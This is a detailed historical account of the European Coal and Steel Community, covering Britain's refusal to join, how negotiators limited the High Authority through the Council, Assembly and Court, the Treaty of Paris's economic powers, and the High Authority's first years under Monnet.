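The government told Parliament on 13 June that it understood why the French had proceeded as they did and still supported their initiative. The governing Labour Party issued a less diplomatic statement, rejecting European integration in the form Schuman proposed. CVCE's *The absence of the United Kingdom*, a collection of documents from these weeks, includes several foreign press reports on the statement. The shipbuilding and engineering unions wrote to the Foreign Office on 26 June to welcome the refusal.

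The Commons debated the plan on 26 and 27 June. One member, quoted in Hansard's *Schuman Plan*, recalled the post-war plan for an international atomic energy agency that would have owned nuclear fuel, run dangerous facilities, licensed research and carried out inspections. He asked what could be more supranational, and pointed out that the Labour government had accepted the idea while the Soviet Union had rejected it as a surrender of sovereignty. He was right that the government had no absolute objection to such bodies. But the atomic agency would have dealt with a new weapon, while the High Authority would have had power over two of Britain's oldest industries and the jobs that depended on them.

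Quintin Hogg, a Conservative, said he was prepared to surrender sovereignty to a higher authority with certain safeguards. Winston Churchill, the leader of the opposition, attacked the government for staying away from the talks.

The government had said in its statement of 3 June that it was working on its own proposals so that it would be ready to make a "constructive contribution". It seems never to have put them to the conference. According to Hansard, Ernest Davies, the junior Foreign Office minister, told the Commons in November that the government had not thought it appropriate to intervene in Paris. Britain did not send observers, though the French kept the British embassy in Paris informed. The clearest British alternative was therefore a different procedure, in which governments would study the scheme together before deciding whether they wanted a binding authority.

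### Whether Britain was excluded or excluded itself

The French put the British under pressure. Ministers had about a day to answer the final text, while Parliament was in recess and Bevin was in hospital. The French had told Adenauer about the plan in advance, but not Bevin. On 3 May, Monnet's group had predicted that Britain would not accept any change that affected its Commonwealth arrangements, and had concluded that only France could act. The group probably did not expect Britain to join, and did not intend to wait for it. The British also had some reason to fear committing themselves to unknown terms, because under Schuman's original procedure parliaments would have ratified the principles before anyone settled the details.

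But by 2 June the French had met part of that objection. They had promised that the treaty would define the High Authority's powers, and had softened the communiqué enough that Morrison and Younger accepted it would not legally bind Britain. The Cabinet also knew that it could join the talks with reservations, as the Dutch had, and chose not to. The ultimatum helps explain why Britain refused when it did, but the main obstacle was the binding authority, which France would not negotiate away and Britain would not accept even as an aim. Britain excluded itself, but the French had set the conference's terms knowing that it might well refuse them.

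Britain's absence probably helped the High Authority keep its binding powers. All six governments at the opening session on 20 June had publicly accepted such a body as their aim, and none wanted to reopen the question, as Bevin's commission would have done. The six still limited the High Authority's powers considerably during the negotiations.

Britain's refusal meant that the High Authority would have no power over British mines and steelworks. The Gisborne Herald (1950) estimated that the countries committed to the plan made about 30 million of Europe's 45 million tons of steel a year.

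## How the treaty negotiators limited the High Authority, 1950–1951

Negotiations opened in Paris on 20 June 1950, with Monnet as chairman and head of the French delegation. Four days later the French gave the other five delegations a working paper as a first draft of the treaty. An Associated Press report, Papers Past's *Heavy Industry of Europe*, described it as a plan for "a virtual international government". The High Authority would control the production and marketing of coal and steel, and would face an annual vote of confidence in a common assembly. Committees of employers, workers and consumers would advise it. The draft also allowed appeals to an arbitration tribunal, but an appeal would not normally suspend the disputed decision.

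Monnet had therefore accepted some supervision by parliamentarians from the start. But the draft had no council of ministers, so governments would have had little say in the High Authority's decisions once they had appointed its members.

### The Dutch demand for a Council of Ministers

Dirk Spierenburg, the chief Dutch negotiator, asked for such a council when the heads of delegation met on 20 July. According to the minutes Ophüls took for the German side (*Sitzung des Organisationsausschusses der Konferenz über den Schuman-Plan in Paris*, 1950), Spierenburg said that his government accepted a supranational body, and that the ministers should sit beside the High Authority and not above it. But he also wanted ministers to be able to give it directives when its work touched on matters the states had not handed over.

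His main example was defence. If coal and steel production had to be shaped for strategic reasons, he argued, only governments could decide how. The next day he added the example of a blockade ordered by the United Nations, and then the regulation of imports and exports in general. The American ambassador in The Hague had reported on 18 July that the Dutch also wanted ministers to have the final word on wage scales.

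Monnet replied that rearmament would simply raise the demand for steel, which the High Authority would have to meet like any other demand. Walter Hallstein, the law professor who led the German delegation, firmly opposed any right to issue directives. He warned that strong powers for ministers would endanger the scheme's supranational character, and the Italian delegate agreed.

Ophüls noted that by the end of the session on 21 July, Monnet was visibly exhausted and his resistance was weakening. Monnet was now inclined to let ministers issue instructions to some extent, and suggested that the lawyers try some wordings. The Belgians and Dutch disagreed with the Germans on every detail, so the lawyers made little progress and had to draft two versions of each important point. On 24 July they decided not to meet again until the heads of delegation had responded to their work.

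Meanwhile, Monnet had met Hallstein and a Dutch delegate, Max Kohnstamm, at his country house on 23 July. According to the German record, published with Ophüls's minutes, Kohnstamm proposed that ministers direct the High Authority on "European necessities", such as defence, full employment and trade policy. Hallstein objected that this made an emergency the norm. He said that even national economics ministers got wartime powers only through special legislation, and that the world would see the High Authority as a "war production board". Monnet agreed, and said that Schuman had reacted in the same way. Although Schuman had presented the plan as a way to prevent war, the group decided to drop the war economy from the discussion, leaving unsettled who would control steel for armaments.

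On 5 August 1950 the heads of delegation agreed on a memorandum, which CVCE's *Rapport sur les travaux poursuivis à Paris* (1950) reproduces. They accepted a Council because the states were merging their sovereignty only in coal and steel, which could not be completely separated from the rest of the economy. The High Authority and the ministers would inform and consult each other. In a few listed cases the ministers could send the High Authority recommendations, but they could not give it instructions.

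Europeana's *Multilateral negotiations* says the Benelux countries jointly demanded the Council in return for accepting an independent High Authority. In the July minutes, however, the Dutch pushed for the Council much harder than the Belgians, whose delegate, Muuls, wanted it to work only in parallel with the High Authority.

Harold Macmillan, a British Conservative, went further than the Dutch that August. He proposed to the assembly of the Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation, that a committee of ministers should appoint the High Authority and stand above it. Schuman answered that the Authority would be autonomous and would therefore have its own responsibilities.

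### Voting in the Council

The heads of delegation left the voting rules until last, along with other questions about how much weight each country would have, because they feared that an early quarrel over them would stall the conference. The talks were already slow. According to CVCE's *Negotiations on the ECSC Treaty*, a dated list of the conference papers, Monnet reported in September that the German delegation had set new conditions, and in October he discussed with Schuman how the dispute over German rearmament was affecting the talks. The Americans were also pressing for articles against cartels. The delegations initialled the treaty on 19 March 1951, and the foreign ministers met on 12 April to finish it and signed it on 18 April.

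The final text is in CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951). Under Article 26, the Council could ask the High Authority to examine any proposal or measure, but could not make the High Authority adopt it. On many questions the High Authority only had to consult the ministers, who did not need to vote, but for certain decisions it needed their concurrence.

Article 28 set the rule for ordinary concurrence. Each of the six states had one vote, and a proposal needed four, including at least one from a state that produced 20 per cent or more of the Community's coal and steel by value. If the vote split three to three, the High Authority could insist on its proposal and submit it for a second reading, where it passed if two states that met the 20 per cent threshold supported it. The treaty did not name these states, but when it was signed only West Germany and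 France produced enough to qualify.

The "smaller states" in this table are Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg:

| In favour | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France and all four smaller states | West Germany | Passes, 5–1 |
| West Germany and three smaller states | France and one smaller state | Passes, 4–2 |
| All four smaller states | France and West Germany | Fails despite a 4–2 majority, because no large producer is in favour |
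| West Germany and two smaller states | France and two smaller states | Fails, 3–3, because only one large producer is in favour |
| France, West Germany and one smaller state | Three smaller states | Passes, 3–3, on a second reading if the High Authority insists |
| France and West Germany | All four smaller states | Fails, 2–4 |

Neither France nor West Germany could block a proposal alone, but either could with the support of two smaller states. Together they could block any proposal, but to pass one they needed two more votes, or one if the High Authority insisted on the proposal. West Germany had considerably more influence than in the Ruhr Authority, where its three votes out of fifteen could never stop what the others wanted.

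The smaller states had less protection than their four votes suggest. The three Benelux countries could not stop a proposal that France, West Germany and Italy supported if the High Authority stood by it. For any one government, the other five could split their votes in 32 ways. Assuming that the High Authority always stood by its proposals after a tie, the German or French vote would decide the outcome in 15 of those cases, and the Dutch or Luxembourg vote in seven. A large producer therefore had roughly twice the influence of a small one. That was still generous to Luxembourg, which produced only a small part of the Community's coal and steel.

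A few decisions required unanimity, which gave every state a veto. These included any decision by the High Authority to set up its own joint financing scheme.

### Choosing the nine members

In July the Belgians and Dutch also wanted each country to have its own representative on the High Authority, or at least the sole right to nominate one. Monnet objected strongly, and most of the committee supported him. Members who represented their countries would have turned the High Authority into a second council of governments.

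Articles 9 to 12 of the treaty created a High Authority of nine members with six-year terms. No country could have more than two members, and none had a guaranteed seat. Members could not take instructions from any government or organisation, and the governments promised not to try to influence them. Members also could not do other paid or unpaid work in business or the professions, or hold an interest in any coal or steel business, while in office or for three years afterwards. Decisions required at least five votes, a majority of the whole membership.

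The governments chose the first eight members by unanimous agreement, and those eight elected the ninth, who needed at least five of their votes. When the first term ended, the governments would again choose eight, but only five of the six had to agree. After that, a third of the members would retire every two years, and the governments and the remaining members would take turns filling the vacancies.

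Each government could veto candidates after the first round, including those the High Authority's members chose themselves. To prevent deadlock, the treaty let another government challenge further vetoes before the Court once a government had rejected two people for a single vacancy, or four in a general or two-yearly renewal. The Court could annul a veto it found abusive. One government could therefore narrow the choice considerably, but could not keep a seat empty indefinitely through vetoes the Court found abusive.

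Schuman's declaration had left every appointment to governments, on the basis of equal representation. The final treaty made the High Authority less dependent on them in this respect. But the governments also chose the president and vice-president from among the members, for terms of only two years, so a president who wanted to stay in office needed their support much sooner than an ordinary member did.

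Governments could not dismiss the members they had appointed. Only the Court could remove an individual member, at the request of the High Authority or the Council, if the member had committed gross misconduct or no longer met the conditions of the office.

### The Assembly's power of dismissal

Monnet had put the Assembly in his first draft, but Hallstein wanted it to have a larger role. On 27 July Monnet showed him a draft memorandum that treated the High Authority and the Court as fully European institutions, and the Council and Assembly as imperfect ones that would eventually be replaced by something better. Hallstein disagreed because he thought only a European parliament could properly supervise a European executive, and that a chamber of governments would have a permanent place in any European federation. He also had a domestic reason, because the German Social Democrats wanted stronger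 parliamentary representation.

By August, the delegations still disagreed about the Assembly's role, which some wanted to widen and others to narrow. They did agree that a small group of independent officials could not hold important powers without answering to someone. They called such unaccountable power an "exorbitant" privilege that no European political system allowed.

The treaty gave the Assembly 78 members. France, West Germany and Italy each sent 18, Belgium and the Netherlands 10 each, and Luxembourg 4. Each state could have its parliament choose delegates from its own members once a year, or hold direct elections. The High Authority had to publish an annual report for the Assembly to debate and answer questions from Assembly members.

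Article 24 let the Assembly pass a motion of censure on the High Authority's annual report. The vote was open and could be held no sooner than three days after the motion was introduced. To pass, the motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast and the support of more than half of the Assembly's 78 members, which meant 52 votes if everyone voted and at least 40 at any turnout. If it passed, all nine members of the High Authority had to resign. The French and German delegates, 36 in all, could not pass a motion without votes from other countries.

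Censure was awkward to use because it was severe. It forced out the whole High Authority, and the Assembly could not use it to remove one member or overturn one decision. The governments chose the replacements, and nothing in the article on censure prevented them from reappointing the people the Assembly had just forced out.

### The Court and economic judgment

Hallstein was also an early supporter of a permanent court. He discussed it with Monnet on 2 July, and the record of their talk appears alongside a letter from the chancellor in Adenauer (1950), *Bundeskanzler Adenauer an den Geschäftsführenden Vorsitzenden der Alliierten Hohen Kommission, Kirkpatrick*. Monnet feared that a permanent tribunal would become the real authority, but accepted that it could help a sound body of law to develop. He had also noticed that Americans liked the idea because they saw it as the beginning of a European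 separation of powers.

Hallstein wanted the judges to settle legal disputes and also to check whether the High Authority had taken proper account of all the important economic considerations. On 20 July the Belgians likewise asked for a permanent court that could rule on economic questions. The next day, Monnet listed only three institutions for the lawyers to work on. The Belgian and Dutch delegates insisted on the Court, and he added it as a fourth institution of equal rank.

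Monnet secured the limits he wanted on the Court's power. In August the delegations ruled out appeals on whether a decision was wise, because such appeals would have left the High Authority with no power of its own. The Court could annul a decision but would then have to send the matter back to the High Authority.

Article 33 of the treaty let states and the Council challenge a decision on four grounds: that the High Authority had no legal power to make it, had broken an important procedural rule, had violated the treaty or a rule of law on its application, or had abused its powers. The judges could not re-examine the High Authority's conclusions from economic facts unless someone accused it of abusing its powers or clearly misreading the law. For example, if the High Authority concluded that demand for steel had fallen, a government could not normally ask the Court to find otherwise, but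 it could ask the Court to annul the resulting decision because the High Authority had skipped a consultation that the treaty required.

Companies could also challenge a decision addressed to them in the Court on the same four grounds, but they could challenge a general rule only as an abuse of power that affected them. All challenges had to begin within a month. A decision stayed in force during the case unless the Court suspended it.

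The delegations made one large exception to the rule on economic judgment. On 2 July a French official had asked what would happen if a government objected to a decision for domestic political reasons, for instance because Belgium thought it upset relations between Walloons and Flemings. Everyone present agreed that the Court could not hear such a case, because the states had given up those arguments when they merged their powers. But by August the delegations wanted the treaty to forbid the High Authority to cause "fundamental and persistent" disturbances in a member state, by which they meant disturbances to its balance of payments, national income and employment.

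Article 37 set out a procedure for a state that thought the High Authority's action, or failure to act, was likely to provoke fundamental and persistent disturbances in its economy. The state first had to raise the matter with the High Authority, which asked the Council for its opinion, decided whether the danger existed, and chose any remedy, while protecting the Community's essential interests. If the state was dissatisfied, it could go to the Court, which could review whether the decision was well founded. This let the judges consider economic questions that Article 33 mostly barred them from reviewing. If the state won, the High Authority still chose the new remedy, within the limits of the judgment.

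The final article did not mention the balance of payments, national income or employment, so the Court would have to decide which disturbances counted as fundamental and persistent. It covered only disturbances in a state's economy, so a government still could not use it to object on purely political grounds.

### Did the limits make it dependent on governments?

Pierre-Étienne Flandin, a former French prime minister who opposed the treaty, thought it left the High Authority unchecked, although the changes made between June 1950 and April 1951 can look like a government takeover of Monnet's technocratic scheme. In *Political aspects of the Schuman plan* (1951), he called it an "illusion" that the Assembly, the Council and the Court would limit the High Authority, and described the scheme as supranational central control "with neither checks nor balances".

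Flandin overstated his case. The Court could annul decisions, the Assembly could dismiss the whole High Authority, and some decisions required the Council's concurrence. But he was right that none of these bodies could run the coal and steel industries in the High Authority's place. The Council did not get the broad right to issue directives that the Dutch had originally wanted. The exceptions were a slump or a serious shortage, when the Council could, by unanimous vote, oblige the High Authority to act if it had failed to do so. The High Authority also had its own income from the levy, and needed the Council's approval only to raise the rate above one per cent.

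The Assembly and the Court also limited the High Authority without putting it under government control. Governments appointed the judges, but companies could bring cases against the High Authority without any government's permission. Several delegations had asked for these limits to make the High Authority accountable. The Germans, who wanted a strong Court and Assembly, were also the most determined opponents of ministerial directives.

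The treaty required the High Authority to obtain concurrence from governments for some of its most drastic measures, including production quotas. Even if the High Authority was certain that a slump justified quotas, France and West Germany could block them by voting together.

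## The powers the Treaty of Paris gave the High Authority

The High Authority needed the Council's concurrence for production quotas and a few other measures. It could use many of its other powers, including inspecting a company's books, limiting its prices and fining it, without the Council's concurrence, though it had to consult the ministers before using some of them. Kohnstamm (1957), who had helped negotiate the treaty as a Dutch delegate, called powers of this kind "governmental" in *The European Coal and Steel Community*, a lecture he gave while he was the High Authority's secretary.

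Paul Reuter, a Paris law professor who also advised the French foreign ministry, argued in *Juridical and Institutional Aspects of the European Regional Communities* that the Community had only "precise and limited powers" over coal and steel, not control of them as such. The governments had written many of the rules into the treaty, so the High Authority's job was largely to apply them. It could use its most drastic powers only after finding that a slump or a serious shortage existed.

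### Binding decisions

Article 14 gave the High Authority three legal instruments. A decision was binding in every detail. A recommendation set a binding goal but let the firm or government choose how to reach it. An opinion had no binding force. The High Authority had to give reasons for whichever it used.

A decision addressed to one firm took effect when the firm received it, and a general decision took effect on publication. No national parliament had to pass a law first. If the High Authority fixed a maximum price for steel, a French steelworks had to respect it even if the French minister had argued against it in the Council. The High Authority mostly had to use recommendations when dealing with governments, and these left each government to decide which of its laws or regulations to change.

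Under Article 80, these rules applied to firms that produced coal or steel in the European territories of the six states. Wholesalers also had to follow the rules on cartels and mergers. The system did not cover shipyards, carmakers and arms factories that only bought steel, so the High Authority could reach them only through their suppliers. It could make steelworks write certain conditions into their sales contracts. If a customer broke those conditions, it could restrict the steelworks' right to deal with that customer. A customer that broke them repeatedly could temporarily lose access to the market.

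The High Authority could not expand its own powers. If it needed to make a decision that the treaty had not provided for, Article 95 required the Council's unanimous agreement, so any government could block it.

The six governments phased the powers in through an annex to the treaty, the *Convention containing the Transitional Provisions*. From its first day the High Authority could demand information and, if necessary, share out scarce supplies. Most of its other powers stayed with governments until the common market in the product concerned opened. It could not collect fines until the Court had published its rules of procedure, because firms could not appeal before then.

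The table lists the main economic powers in the treaty text published by CVCE. The Consultative Committee had 30 to 51 members, with equal numbers of seats for producers, for workers, and for consumers and dealers combined. The High Authority had to consult the committee on many measures but did not have to follow its advice. When a fine was based on turnover, only the firm's coal and steel sales counted.

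| Power | Trigger | Consent needed | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and inspection (Article 47) | The High Authority needed the facts for its work | None | 1% of annual turnover, plus 5% of average daily turnover for each day of continued refusal |
| Levy on production (49–50) | Set every year | None up to 1%; two-thirds of the Council above that | Surcharge of 5% for each quarter of delay |
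| Ban on outside finance for an investment (54) | The project would need subsidies or protection that the treaty forbade | None, after hearing the parties | The amount wrongly spent |
| Production quotas (58) | Manifest crisis | Council concurrence, after consulting the Consultative Committee | The value of the excess output |
| Allocation of supplies (59) | Serious shortage | Unanimous Council; if it could not agree, the High Authority acted alone | Twice the value of goods that a firm failed to make or deliver, or diverted |
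| Maximum prices (61) | The treaty's objectives required them | Consultation of the Council and the Consultative Committee | Twice the value of the irregular sales, or four times for a second offence |
| Minimum prices (61) | Manifest crisis, present or imminent | Same as for maximum prices | Same as for maximum prices |
| Orders to a dominant firm (66.7) | The firm did not comply with a recommendation against misusing its position | Consultation of the government concerned | Same as for quotas, allocation or prices |
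| Measures against a state (88) | The state broke the treaty and missed the deadline for putting it right | Two-thirds of the Council | Withheld payments and trade measures by other states |

### Inspection, the levy and investment

To allocate coal or enforce quotas, the High Authority needed to know what each firm produced and sold. Under Article 47 it could demand any information it needed for its work and check what firms told it. Article 86 gave its inspectors the same rights in each country as that country's own tax officers. Governments therefore did not have to agree on a common inspection law, but inspectors' rights could differ between countries. The High Authority had to tell the government concerned about each inspector's status and task, and either the High Authority or that government could ask national officials to help.

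The High Authority could have fined a steelworks with annual sales of $100 million up to $1 million for withholding information or knowingly giving false figures. If the firm kept refusing, the High Authority could have added up to about $13,700 a day, which over a year would have come to $5 million, five times the maximum original fine.

Firms competed across borders, so they had reason to worry about who might see the information. The treaty therefore prohibited the High Authority from disclosing business secrets, in particular a firm's costs and trading relationships. A firm harmed by a leak could sue.

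The High Authority charged its levy on the average value of each product. At the one per cent limit, a producer would have paid a dollar on a tonne of steel with an average value of $100. To charge more than one per cent, the High Authority needed the votes of four of the six governments. Because firms paid the levy directly to the High Authority, no government could cut off its income by withholding a contribution, as a member of the Ruhr Authority could have done.

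The presidents of the High Authority, the Council, the Assembly and the Court together fixed staff numbers and pay scales and combined the institutions' estimates of their administrative costs. Once they had adopted the combined estimate, the High Authority could collect the money. Neither the Council nor the Assembly voted on a budget. According to a European Parliament study of budgetary powers, the treaty had no budgetary procedure in the usual sense, and the High Authority simply reported to the Assembly each year.

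The treaty limited how the High Authority could use its money. It could spend the levy on administration, research and grants for workers who lost their jobs when firms modernised, but the worker's government normally had to match any such grant. It could also borrow money, but only to make loans, and it could use the levy to cover shortfalls in repaying its debts.

Article 54 let the High Authority lend to coal and steel firms for investment and guarantee their loans from other lenders. If the Council agreed unanimously, the High Authority could also help finance other works whose main purpose was to raise coal and steel output, cut costs or make the products easier to sell.

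The High Authority could require firms to submit their investment plans in advance and could publish an opinion on each one. A steelworks that wanted to build a rolling mill could go ahead despite an unfavourable opinion, although lenders might have hesitated. If the High Authority found that the mill could not be financed or run without forbidden subsidies or protection, its opinion became a binding decision, and the firm could build the mill only with its own funds. The governments exempted projects for which firms had placed orders before March 1951.

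This was much less than the common investment plan Schuman had proposed for the transition. *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) explains that the governments had little interest in planning the two industries together and mostly wanted resources to rebuild their own industries. Article 46 let the High Authority publish forecasts of output and general programmes for modernisation, but the forecasts were not binding.

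### Production quotas in a slump

If steel orders fell sharply in all six countries and mills began to lay off workers, Article 57 would require the High Authority to prefer indirect means. It might set minimum prices, recommend action against cheap imports, or ask governments to bring forward orders for railways or other public services.

If the High Authority concludes that these measures are not enough, it can find that the Community faces a manifest crisis. The treaty does not define the term or say how far demand must fall, so the nine members must use their judgement. The High Authority then consults the Consultative Committee, allowing at least ten days if it sets a deadline, before asking the Council for its concurrence. If the High Authority does nothing, any government can ask the Council to order quotas, which the Council can do only by unanimous vote.

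With the Council's approval, the High Authority consults the firms and sets a fair quota for each. For example, it could limit a steelworks to 250,000 tonnes for a quarter. If its inspectors find that the works made 270,000 tonnes, it must hear the firm's explanation before imposing a fine. The fine can be as high as the value of the extra 20,000 tonnes, which is $2 million at $100 a tonne. A fine that large would take everything the firm earned from selling the extra steel, and the firm would still have to pay for the ore, coke and labour used to make it.

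The treaty also allowed a milder system, in which the High Authority could set a reference level of output and charge a levy on each tonne above it. It had to use the proceeds to support firms whose output had fallen below the expected level, mainly so that they could keep their workers. This resembled the pre-war steel cartel's common fund, except that members could not threaten to leave, because firms could not opt out and the treaty bound the states for fifty years without a withdrawal clause.

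Quotas were easier to end than to impose. If the High Authority proposed ending them, they ended unless all six ministers in the Council voted to keep them. If a government proposed it, they ended unless a majority of the Council, including France or West Germany, voted to keep them. Three governments could therefore end quotas, as could France and West Germany together.

### Price limits

Under Article 61 the High Authority had to consult the Council and the Consultative Committee on whether to set price limits and at what level, but it could then set them even if every minister objected. If it had not acted, ministers could call for price limits, but even a unanimous Council could only invite it to set them. The High Authority could set minimum prices when a manifest crisis was imminent, so it could use them earlier in a slump than quotas.

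The treaty does not explain why quotas needed concurrence and price limits did not. One plausible reason is that minimum prices left mills to compete for the remaining orders, while quotas would have made the High Authority decide how much work each country's mills got. Minimum prices could still have hurt some countries badly, particularly those that bought most of their steel from others. The High Authority had to consider the industries that used coal and steel when it set a price limit.

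It also enforced rules on ordinary pricing. Under Article 60, firms had to publish their prices and could not charge customers different prices for comparable orders based on nationality. A mill could not charge more than its published price, but it could charge less to match a competitor's offer, within limits that the High Authority could set. Breaking these rules carried the same fines as breaking a price limit. The rules gave legal force to Schuman's promise that French and German buyers would get coal and steel on identical terms.

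### Sharing out supplies in a shortage

Disagreement among the Council's ministers might prevent quotas in a slump, but in a shortage it allowed the High Authority to act alone. After consulting the Consultative Committee and finding a serious shortage that indirect means could not solve, the High Authority put the matter to the Council. The Council could stop it from proposing measures only by a unanimous vote.

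The Council then decided, again unanimously, how much coal and steel should go to the two industries, to exports and to other users. The High Authority would use these priorities to set production programmes that firms had to carry out. If the ministers could not agree unanimously, Article 59 required the High Authority to divide the supplies among the member states. It had to base each state's share on its consumption and exports, regardless of where the coal or steel came from.

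France and Luxembourg, whose steelworks depended on Ruhr coke, had a strong interest in this rule. In a coke shortage, West Germany could not claim a larger share on the grounds that the mines were on its territory. It also could not protect its supplies by blocking an agreement in the Council, because the decision would then have passed to the High Authority. A refusal by the consuming countries would have had the same effect, so any government that distrusted the High Authority's judgement had some reason to compromise.

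The High Authority divided supplies for the coal and steel industries among individual firms, but each government distributed the rest of its national share to households, railways and factories. If a government favoured these users so heavily that its steelworks made less steel, the High Authority would deduct the lost output from that country's next steel allocation. If a country exported less than planned, the High Authority could redistribute the amount that country had kept.

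The High Authority could fine firms up to twice the value of the goods involved if they ignored a production programme or diverted supplies. This was more than the maximum fine for exceeding a quota, perhaps because a firm could sell scarce coal outside the system at a very high price. With the Council's concurrence, the High Authority could also restrict exports to countries outside the Community.

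### Orders to a dominant firm

The High Authority could also intervene in a single company without waiting for a slump or a shortage. Article 66.7 covered any firm, public or private, whose dominance in the market for a product shielded it from effective competition in a substantial part of the Community. If the firm used that position against the treaty's purposes, the High Authority first sent it a recommendation. If the firm did not comply within a reasonable time, the High Authority could set its prices and conditions of sale or tell it what to produce and deliver.

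The High Authority had to consult a dominant firm's government before setting the firm's prices, but it did not need the Council's approval. A government that owned a dominant coal company could therefore have had to accept the prices the High Authority set, although the company could challenge the decision in the Court. Separate rules on cartels and mergers let the High Authority forbid agreements and break up unlawful combinations.

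### Why it could punish firms more easily than states

The High Authority relied on the legal system of a firm's country to collect a fine. Under Article 92, a minister in each government had to certify that the decision was authentic and attach the usual national writ of execution. The national authorities then enforced it like any other order. They could not reconsider whether the fine was justified, and only the Community's Court could suspend it. The firm could appeal the fine to that Court and argue that the rule it had broken was itself unlawful. If a firm owed money, the High Authority could withhold any payments it owed the firm.

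The procedure against a state was longer and ended in much weaker penalties. If a government subsidised its steelworks in breach of Article 4, the High Authority would hear its defence under Article 88, record the breach in a reasoned decision and set a deadline for ending the subsidy. The government had two months to appeal to the Court. If its appeal failed or it missed the deadline, the High Authority could impose penalties only with the agreement of two-thirds of the Council. The article did not stop the accused government from voting.

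With that majority, the High Authority could withhold money it owed the state, though this mattered only if the sum was significant. It could also let the other members depart from the common market's rules to offset the damage, for example by putting a duty on the subsidised steel, but this could hurt their own steel users too. The state could appeal to the Court against these measures. If they failed, the High Authority had to take the matter back to the Council, and the treaty set out no further penalty.

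According to Reuter, the difference arose because the Community had no physical force of its own. It could rely on national governments to carry out its orders against firms, whose property courts and officials could seize. Against the governments themselves, which had no such authority above them, it was no stronger than other international bodies. The governments that wrote the treaty also had an obvious interest in avoiding fines on themselves.

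The High Authority's power over firms therefore depended on governments' cooperation. If a minister refused to attach the writ to a fine on a national steel company, the High Authority would have had to use the slow procedure against the state. But the governments had promised in Article 86 to carry out the Community's decisions, so a refusal would have been a clear breach that the Court could confirm.

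The High Authority still had a stronger position against states than the Commission, the executive of the European Economic Community, which the same six countries founded in 1957. The Commission could take a government to court, but the judges could only declare that the government had failed to meet its obligations. Alter and Steinberg, who contrast the two executives, conclude that the governments wanted less supranational control in the new Community than they had accepted for coal and steel.

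### What the treaty left to governments and owners

Article 5 committed the Community to "limited direct intervention". It was to intervene directly in production and the market only when absolutely necessary, and to use as little administrative machinery as possible. In normal times, the High Authority was mainly supposed to keep competition fair, provide information and help firms invest.

Article 83 left the ownership of mines and steelworks unchanged. Owners, private or public, still appointed the managers, received the profits and bore the losses. The High Authority could limit what a firm produced in a slump and direct its production in a shortage, but it could not take ownership of the firm or use the levy or its loans to buy mines. It could force a sale only to undo an unlawful merger. The European Parliament study describes coal and steel production as belonging to the Community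 rather than to its member states. That may be a loose reference to the High Authority's powers, but it misdescribes ownership.

The High Authority did not own the coal and steel firms. It could offer a loan for a new steelworks or help retrain miners after an inefficient mine closed, but it generally had to leave the decision to build or close to the firm. It also had to justify its orders under a particular article of the treaty and defend them in court if a firm objected, whereas an owner can instruct a manager without citing a legal basis.

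The treaty also left wages and social benefits to existing national arrangements. Under Article 68, however, the High Authority could recommend a remedy if a firm undercut its competitors by paying abnormally low wages for its region, or cut wages in order to compete. It could fine a firm that ignored the recommendation up to twice what it had saved on labour. Governments could still let wages fall as part of a general policy to correct their balance of payments.

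Trade with the rest of the world remained mostly in national hands. Each government set its own tariffs on coal and steel from outside the Community, within any upper and lower limits the Council had unanimously agreed. Governments also issued import and export licences, which the High Authority could supervise. Taxes, exchange rates and general economic policy stayed national, though they could affect steel prices just as much. Alter and Steinberg consider exchange rates, national regulations and cheap government loans the main causes of market distortion, and note that the Community was not designed to deal with them.

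None of the treaty's hundred articles deals with arms production. The negotiators dropped the subject in July 1950, and the economic powers they agreed on were poorly suited to preventing rearmament. The High Authority could impose production quotas only when demand fell, but a government that was rearming would raise demand for steel. In a shortage, a government could give its arms factories priority when distributing its national share, and it could veto any Council plan that set different priorities. An inspector might notice that a steelworks was selling more to an arms manufacturer, but the High Authority had no power to stop the sale on military grounds.

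Kohnstamm thought countries would lose the means and the wish to fight one another as they got used to running their resources together, and he expected this to do more to prevent war than the Community's use of its powers. Schuman had proposed public reports to the United Nations, but the treaty only required the High Authority to keep the UN regularly informed of the Community's work.

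## The High Authority at work under Monnet and Mayer, 1952–1957

The nine members of the High Authority first met in Luxembourg on 10 August 1952, with Jean Monnet as president. France, West Germany and Belgium each had two members, and Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had one each. *From the Schuman Declaration to the birth of the ECSC* (Piodi, 2010), a history drawn from the European Parliament's archives, describes the members' backgrounds. Heinz Potthoff had represented West Germany on the Ruhr Authority, and Léon Daum had been a director of a French steel company. Paul Finet, whom the other eight elected, was a Belgian trade unionist. Before joining, Dirk Spierenburg had wanted ministers to give the High Authority directives.

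Many of the first officials came from the treaty delegations or from Monnet's planning office in Paris. By January 1953 the High Authority had 280 staff, 60 of them in the translation service. Monnet refused to set up separate coal and steel departments, because he expected each to develop its own approach and so undermine the common market.

### Opening the common market

The common market in coal, iron ore and scrap opened on 10 February 1953, and the market in steel on 1 May. Special steels followed on 1 August 1954, delayed by fears of upheaval that Piodi says proved unfounded.

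Before the common market first opened, the High Authority asked the six governments to repeal the rules that hampered trade among them in coal, iron ore and scrap. PACE's *Activities of the Community*, a report to the Council of Europe's assembly on the first eight months, records that the governments abolished import and export duties, quantity limits and restrictions on foreign currency for these purchases. They also stopped setting different prices for home and foreign buyers and ended the worst discrimination in freight rates.

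*The beginning of a federated Europe* (1953), an article in the American forces' newspaper Stars and Stripes, said that the six member countries would give up "sovereign rights of control" over steel on 1 May. This was an exaggeration, since owners still ran the mills and governments still set tariffs against the rest of the world. But a government could no longer use customs duties to protect its steelworks from competitors in the other five countries.

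Freight rates took longer to change. Railways charged for a journey across a frontier as two separate hauls, so it cost more than a domestic journey of the same length. By May 1955 the governments had agreed on through rates for international rail traffic, to take effect in two stages. Monnet had said that ending these breaks at the border would be "a second foundation of the Common Market". Barge traffic was harder to bring under common rules, and talks on it continued.

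The High Authority treated each product differently. It left iron ore prices free. Coal was the main source of energy and some grades were scarce, so the High Authority feared that suddenly freeing coal prices would push them up. It set average and maximum prices for each mining region and category of coal, and temporarily allowed some state subsidies to continue. Even Ludwig Erhard, West Germany's economics minister and a strong supporter of free markets, thought a free market in coal was impossible. The Court later confirmed that the High Authority could cap prices in one part of the common market and leave them free elsewhere.

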